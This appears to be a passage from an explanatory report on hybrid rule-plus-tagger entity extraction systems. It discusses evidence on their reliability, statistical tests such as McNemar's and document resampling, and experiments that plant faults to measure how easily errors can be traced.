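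 Testing new rules on labelled messages would catch such problems, and it would be cheap if the team stored the extracted symptoms.

After the launch, nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as false alarms, while 38% of the flagged messages in the test set were false alarms. The test messages may have been harder, or the nurses may have left some false alarms unmarked. According to the paper, the test relied on clinicians because nurses label under time pressure.

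This task is simpler than tagging because the system makes a single yes-or-no decision about each message, so it can't get boundaries wrong or disturb neighbouring labels. The rules also work on a fixed list of symptoms, whereas rules around a tagger have to handle names nobody has listed. The result shows that a program can take over a final decision without an obvious loss when experts can state the rules for it, but nobody can write comparable rules for deciding whether "Jordan" is a person or a country.

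*Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on a different task, extracting greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. A language model finds the relevant pages and reconstructs the tables. Rules then read the numbers, convert the units and check each figure against the page text. On 200 reports, the exact-match score was 0.45 with rules alone, 0.72 with a single call to GPT-4o, and 0.96 with the full system.

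The full system also uses the model in several separate steps, and no version removes only the rules, so the gain from 0.72 to 0.96 can't be credited to the rules alone. The score fell to 0.75 without table reconstruction, which relies mainly on the model. It fell to 0.78 without the step that ties each figure to its evidence, which uses both fixed checks and the model.

There is some evidence that fixed checks are safer than asking a model to check itself. Zheng and colleagues also built versions in which several copies of the model discussed the figures freely. These scored between 0.48 and 0.59, below the single call, because the copies often replaced correct figures with wrong ones. Burkin found something similar in de-identification, where recall fell by 24.6 points and precision rose by only 3.3 when the language model reviewed its own findings.

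Checking that each number appears in the report works well for emissions figures, because a number that isn't there must be wrong unless the scan is faulty. The same check can't find a tagger's errors, because every token a tagger labels is already in the text. A language model can list identifiers that aren't in the note, so Burkin's program looks up each listed item and drops any it doesn't find. This catches made-up names, but it can't catch a drug name listed as a surname or a patient's name that the model left out.

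## What evidence would show that a hybrid is more reliable?

Adding rules to a modern tagger usually changed its F1 score by less than a point. A hybrid might still be more reliable than the tagger alone, because F1 gives every entity the same weight and is usually measured on a single collection of text.

### Beyond the average score

A tagger is reliable if it finds the entities that are important not to miss, works about as well on text from another source or a later period, and makes few new errors after someone repairs it. A hybrid is more reliable than its tagger alone if it does better on at least one of these measures and isn't clearly worse on the others.

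An average can hide serious errors. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) gives the example of a medical system that is right 95% of the time but makes most of its errors on patients from one under-represented group, for whom it would be very unreliable. Similarly, Presidio's overall recall in de-identification did not show that it missed every case number. A team therefore has to decide before the test which entity types are most harmful to miss, and include enough examples of each. Even a system that finds all 50 case numbers in a test set could still miss up to about 6% of case numbers in the long run.

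Showing that a hybrid stays reliable requires testing it on text from outside its original dataset. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) tested more than 20 models on a new test set in the style of CoNLL-2003, made from text written in 2020. Some models performed much better than others on the newer text. Large transformers, plenty of labelled examples, and pretraining text close in date to the test set all helped. A rule layer needs the same kind of test, since lists of companies and politicians also go out of date.

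To measure new errors, a team has to compare the old and new versions case by case. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT with its larger version to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of answers went from right to wrong, a change called a negative flip. After Cai and colleagues trained their voice-command parser on more data, negative flips made up about 21% of its errors.

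Hybrids are most likely to do better on this last measure, because editing a rule has more limited effects than retraining a model. But developers can also make retraining more stable. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same BERT model, an average of 4.31% of its answers across seven tasks went from right to wrong. Taking a majority vote of five models cut this to 1.90%. A fair test would compare rule edits with retraining that uses a method like this.

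### Four systems and equal hours

Most experiments with rule layers compare a tagger with the same tagger plus rules. The hybrid therefore benefits from hours of expert work that the tagger never received. A fair comparison has four systems:

| System | How people spend the hours |
|---|---|
| Tagger alone | No further work |
| Rules alone | Writing and checking rules |
| Hybrid | Writing and checking rules for use with the tagger |
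| Relabelled tagger | Correcting and adding training labels, then retraining |

If the hybrid beats the tagger alone, the rules helped. It also has to beat the tagger retrained on relabelled data to show that writing rules was a good use of the time. If the hybrid does no better than the rules alone, the team doesn't need the tagger.

The people who write the rules or relabel the training data must not see the test set. Megagon Labs' *Supporting Humans in the Information Extraction Loop* describes how people who build extraction systems explore the data, write a rule, check it, and revise it until they are satisfied. If they check it on the test set, they will end up with rules that fit its particular names and number formats. The team should keep separate documents for writing and checking rules, and someone else should hold back the test documents until all four systems are final.

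Ngai and Yarowsky ran part of this comparison in *Rule Writing or Annotation*. Seven graduate students labelled simple noun phrases in newspaper text, and 17 advanced computer science students wrote rules to mark them. Both groups had the same 100 correctly labelled sentences as a guide. The annotators labelled ten batches of 50 sentences, averaging 17 minutes per batch. A program chose the sentences on which several versions of the model disagreed most, and this roughly halved the labelled text needed to reach a given score.

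The systems trained on labels had a higher average F1 at every amount of working time. The difference was significant at 100 minutes (P < 0.02) and stayed significant until at least two and a half hours (P < 0.05). After that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion. Ngai and Yarowsky's comparison favoured the rule writers, because it used only the best six of them but all seven annotators.

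This is good evidence that labelling can be a better use of time than writing rules, at least for people who aren't specialists in either. The program that learned from the labels was Ramshaw and Marcus's, which produces a list of rules, so the result isn't evidence against readable rules. The experiment also didn't test a hybrid, and its training and test sentences came from the same newspaper. Modern taggers start with much more information about language, so both the labels and the rules might add less.

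An hour of rule writing doesn't always cost the same as an hour of annotation. Ngai and Yarowsky assumed that both cost $12 an hour, plus 12 to 24 cents for the computer, so 100 minutes of either cost about $20. A professional rule developer may cost much more than an annotator. The hours also have to include adapting the rules to a new collection. *Towards Efficient Named-Entity Rule Induction for Customizability* (Nagesh, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2012) describes building and customising rules by hand as complex and labour-intensive.

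Ngai and Yarowsky also disagree with the usual view that rules are easier to maintain. Two people's labelled sentences can go into one file, but a new rule writer has to understand how the existing rules interact before adding to them. They think it is difficult, "if not impossible", for one rule writer to take over from another, but this was their judgment and they didn't test a handover.

### Forty fixes and twenty-five new errors

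Suppose a tagger and a hybrid label the same test text. The hybrid's rules fix 40 of the tagger's errors and create 25 new ones, for a net gain of 15. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain such a gain. It uses only the 65 labels on which one system is right and the other is wrong. If the rules made no difference to overall accuracy, each of these labels would be as likely to be a fix as a new error.

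With $f$ fixes and $b$ new errors, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(f-b)^2}{f+b}=\frac{(40-25)^2}{65}\approx 3.46$$

This gain is not significant at the 5% level, because the test statistic does not exceed 3.84. If the rules had no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

Changing a single label could change the result. With 41 fixes and 24 new errors, the statistic would be 4.45, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on the version of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, to correct for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. In the original example, that lowers the statistic to 3.02. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish language models, instead calculates the exact coin-toss probability, which is about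 8% in the original example.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test because they only want to know whether compressing a model has made it worse. A one-sided test of whether the rules helped would give about 4%, below the 5% threshold, so a team that chose this version after seeing the results could call the same 40 fixes and 25 new errors significant. Rules can make a tagger worse as well as better, so the two-sided test is right here, and the team should commit to it in advance.

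The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the text has 10,000 tokens and both systems label about 96% of them correctly. The gain of 15 labels is then 0.15 percentage points. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate texts, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.28 points, too large to detect that gain. With pairing, it is only about 0.08 points, because the labels on which the systems agree add no uncertainty.

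McNemar's test compares two systems on items that each gets either right or wrong. Token labels qualify, and so do the true entities in a text, which each system either finds or misses. But F1 also depends on the false entities a system predicts, which a test on the true entities leaves out, so testing a difference in F1 requires another method.

### When one document supplies the whole gain

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the 65 changes are independent, which is rarely true in real text. A medical record may repeat a patient's surname many times, and a rule that recognises the surname once will probably recognise it every time.

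Suppose the test set has 100 documents, and 15 of the 40 fixes are the same surname in one long record. The other 25 fixes and the 25 new errors each occur in a different document. Without that record, the net gain is zero. McNemar's statistic is still 3.46 because it treats the 15 fixes as independent.

Resampling whole documents corrects this:

1. Draw 100 documents at random from the 100 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some documents will appear more than once, and others not at all.
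2. Score both systems on the drawn documents and record the difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it includes zero, the test hasn't shown a clear gain.

In this example, about 37% of the draws leave out the long record, and then the gain is zero on average. About 18% include it twice. The uncertainty is also easy to calculate directly. If $d_j$ is the net gain in document $j$, $\bar d$ is the average net gain per document, and $D$ is the number of documents, the standard error of the total gain is

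$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{D}(d_j-\bar d)^2}=\sqrt{15^2+50-2.25}\approx 16.5$$

If all 65 changes were independent, the standard error would be about 8.1, and the gain of 15 would be 1.9 standard errors. Because the changes are not independent, the gain is only 0.9 standard errors.

The same method works for F1, recall on one entity type, or any other score. If several notes concern the same patient, the team should resample patients instead of notes. Resampling cannot show how the systems would do at another hospital, so the team still needs text from one. It also does not capture the chance variation between training runs, so the team has to train the relabelled tagger several times.

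### Planting faults

The most direct way to test whether a hybrid's errors are easier to trace is to plant faults in known places and ask maintainers to find them. A significant gain in accuracy doesn't show that tracing is easier.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a simple test using errors planted in training data. Researchers flip the labels of, say, 10% of the training examples, then measure how many of the flipped labels people find with the help of explanations and how much the model improves after relabelling.

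The result may depend on the kind of fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) deliberately introduced four kinds, including misleading clues in the background and wrong training labels. The explanations it tested scored parts of the input by their effect on the output. They could be used to detect reliance on the background, but not to conclusively distinguish mislabelled examples from normal ones.

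The maintainers also mustn't know what they are looking for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have often revealed misleading clues that people already suspected, but seem less effective at revealing unexpected ones. The nearest-neighbour search for conflicting drug-dose labels had a similar weakness.

For a hybrid tagger, a team could plant faults such as these:

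| Location | Planted fault | What maintainers see |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Label football clubs as locations in 20 reports | The tagger marks clubs as places |
| Rules | Delete the filter for street abbreviations | "James" in "James St." becomes a person |
| Tokenisation | Stop splitting titles from surnames | "Dr.Smith" becomes one token, so the name has the wrong boundary |

The maintainers receive the system, its logs, its training data and a list of its errors. Some copies of the system should have no planted fault, to show how often people blame something that works. Each maintainer should work on some faults in the hybrid and others in the plain tagger, with the assignments reversed for a second group, so that a few skilled people don't decide the result. The plain tagger should come with good debugging tools too, such as segment influence and a list of the training examples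 with the highest loss.

The team then records the share of faults located, the time taken, and the number of new errors after the repair. It has to define "located" in advance, because "something is wrong with the training data" is a less useful finding than one that names the mislabelled football reports. It also needs a time limit. Reporting the share found after 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour is better than averaging the time over only the faults that people found, because that average would make a system look quick to debug if they gave up on all its hard ones.

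A plain tagger has no rule faults, so a fair comparison with a hybrid uses only faults that both systems can have. Suppose maintainers find 4 of 10 label faults in either system, and 9 of 10 rule faults in the hybrid. The hybrid's overall rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%, compared with 40% for the tagger, even though maintainers are no better at finding bad training labels in the hybrid. The team should report rule faults separately, as an additional source of trouble that is easy to trace.

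Counting real errors from a log creates the same problem. Suppose a hybrid makes 1,000 errors, 880 from the tagger and 120 from rules that correct the tagger's output. The log shows which component caused each error, but it shows the exact rule for only 120. The team could accurately report that 100% of errors are traceable or that 12% are, depending on whether it means traceable to a component or to a rule.

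Even the 12% of errors that are traceable may not be an improvement. If the rules fixed 150 of the tagger's errors and introduced the 120 traceable ones, the tagger alone made 1,030 errors. The hybrid is slightly more accurate, but the 880 errors that remain from the tagger are as hard to explain as before. The 120 traceable errors exist only because someone added rules, and adding worse rules would raise the traceable share further.

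### Finding the component to blame

Researchers have developed ways to trace an error in a multi-component system to the component that caused it, though mostly outside tagging. *PROBER* tested its debugger on a Yahoo system that collected the names, addresses and phone numbers of shoe shops from web pages. In one wrong record, the shop's name was "AUSTIN, TX" and the phone number was missing. The cause was an early component that had divided the page in the wrong places. Fixing the division corrected this record and others from the same page.

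To trace a wrong record through a component, the debugger reruns the component with fewer inputs until removing any one of those left would make the record disappear. A person then has to inspect only the remaining inputs. The method works for components in which adding an input never removes an output, but many rule layers don't meet this condition. For example, if a rule drops any person's name that overlaps with an organisation, finding one more organisation can remove a person from the output. The method also deals mainly with wrong outputs, and *PROBER* leaves most of the work on missing outputs for the future.

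Choosing what to inspect is a separate problem in a large system. *Minimizing Uncertainty in Pipelines* (2012) addresses which intermediate results a person should check to most reduce uncertainty about the final output.

Another approach is to correct one component's output and see whether the final result improves. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a system that captions photographs. One component detects objects and activities, a second writes possible captions, and a third chooses among them. Crowd workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrections. Other workers then judged the captions.

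| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
| Caption chooser | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the chooser. Some corrections made captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. Removing the computer from the list caused the caption writer to replace the bear with a person, evidently because it gave a bear in glasses a low probability.

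Tagging teams could run this experiment easily, because the reference labels can serve as the corrected output. The rule that turns every location in a football report into an organisation causes all 20 of the hybrid's errors, so they would remain even if the tagger's labels were perfect. Removing the rule alone would bring back the old tagger's 80 errors. The errors disappear only if the team corrects the tagger's labels and removes the rule.

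This kind of test shows which component to improve, but not whether a maintainer could have found the fault from the logs. The crowd workers knew which component they were correcting. Nushi and colleagues measured caption quality and cost ($1,850 for the full set of corrections), not how long engineers needed to diagnose a fault.

### What researchers have timed

No published experiment appears to have compared how quickly or accurately people find and repair faults in a hybrid and in a plain tagger.

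The closest measurement comes from the IBM patent by Chiticariu and colleagues, in which rule developers reported taking 3 to 15 minutes to devise, implement and test each change, but they had no statistical tagger to repair. Ngai and Yarowsky timed people building systems, not fixing them. *PROBER* counted how many records a person would have to inspect, without timing anyone. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* included a study in which 54 people tried to identify defective models, but those models weren't hybrid taggers.

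A first study could be small. Giving 12 maintainers six faults each would produce 36 attempts on the hybrid and 36 on the plain tagger. If they located 24 faults in the hybrid and 14 in the tagger, the difference would be significant at the 5% level, provided the attempts were independent. Attempts by the same person aren't fully independent, so a careful analysis would resample maintainers, as it resamples documents when comparing accuracy.
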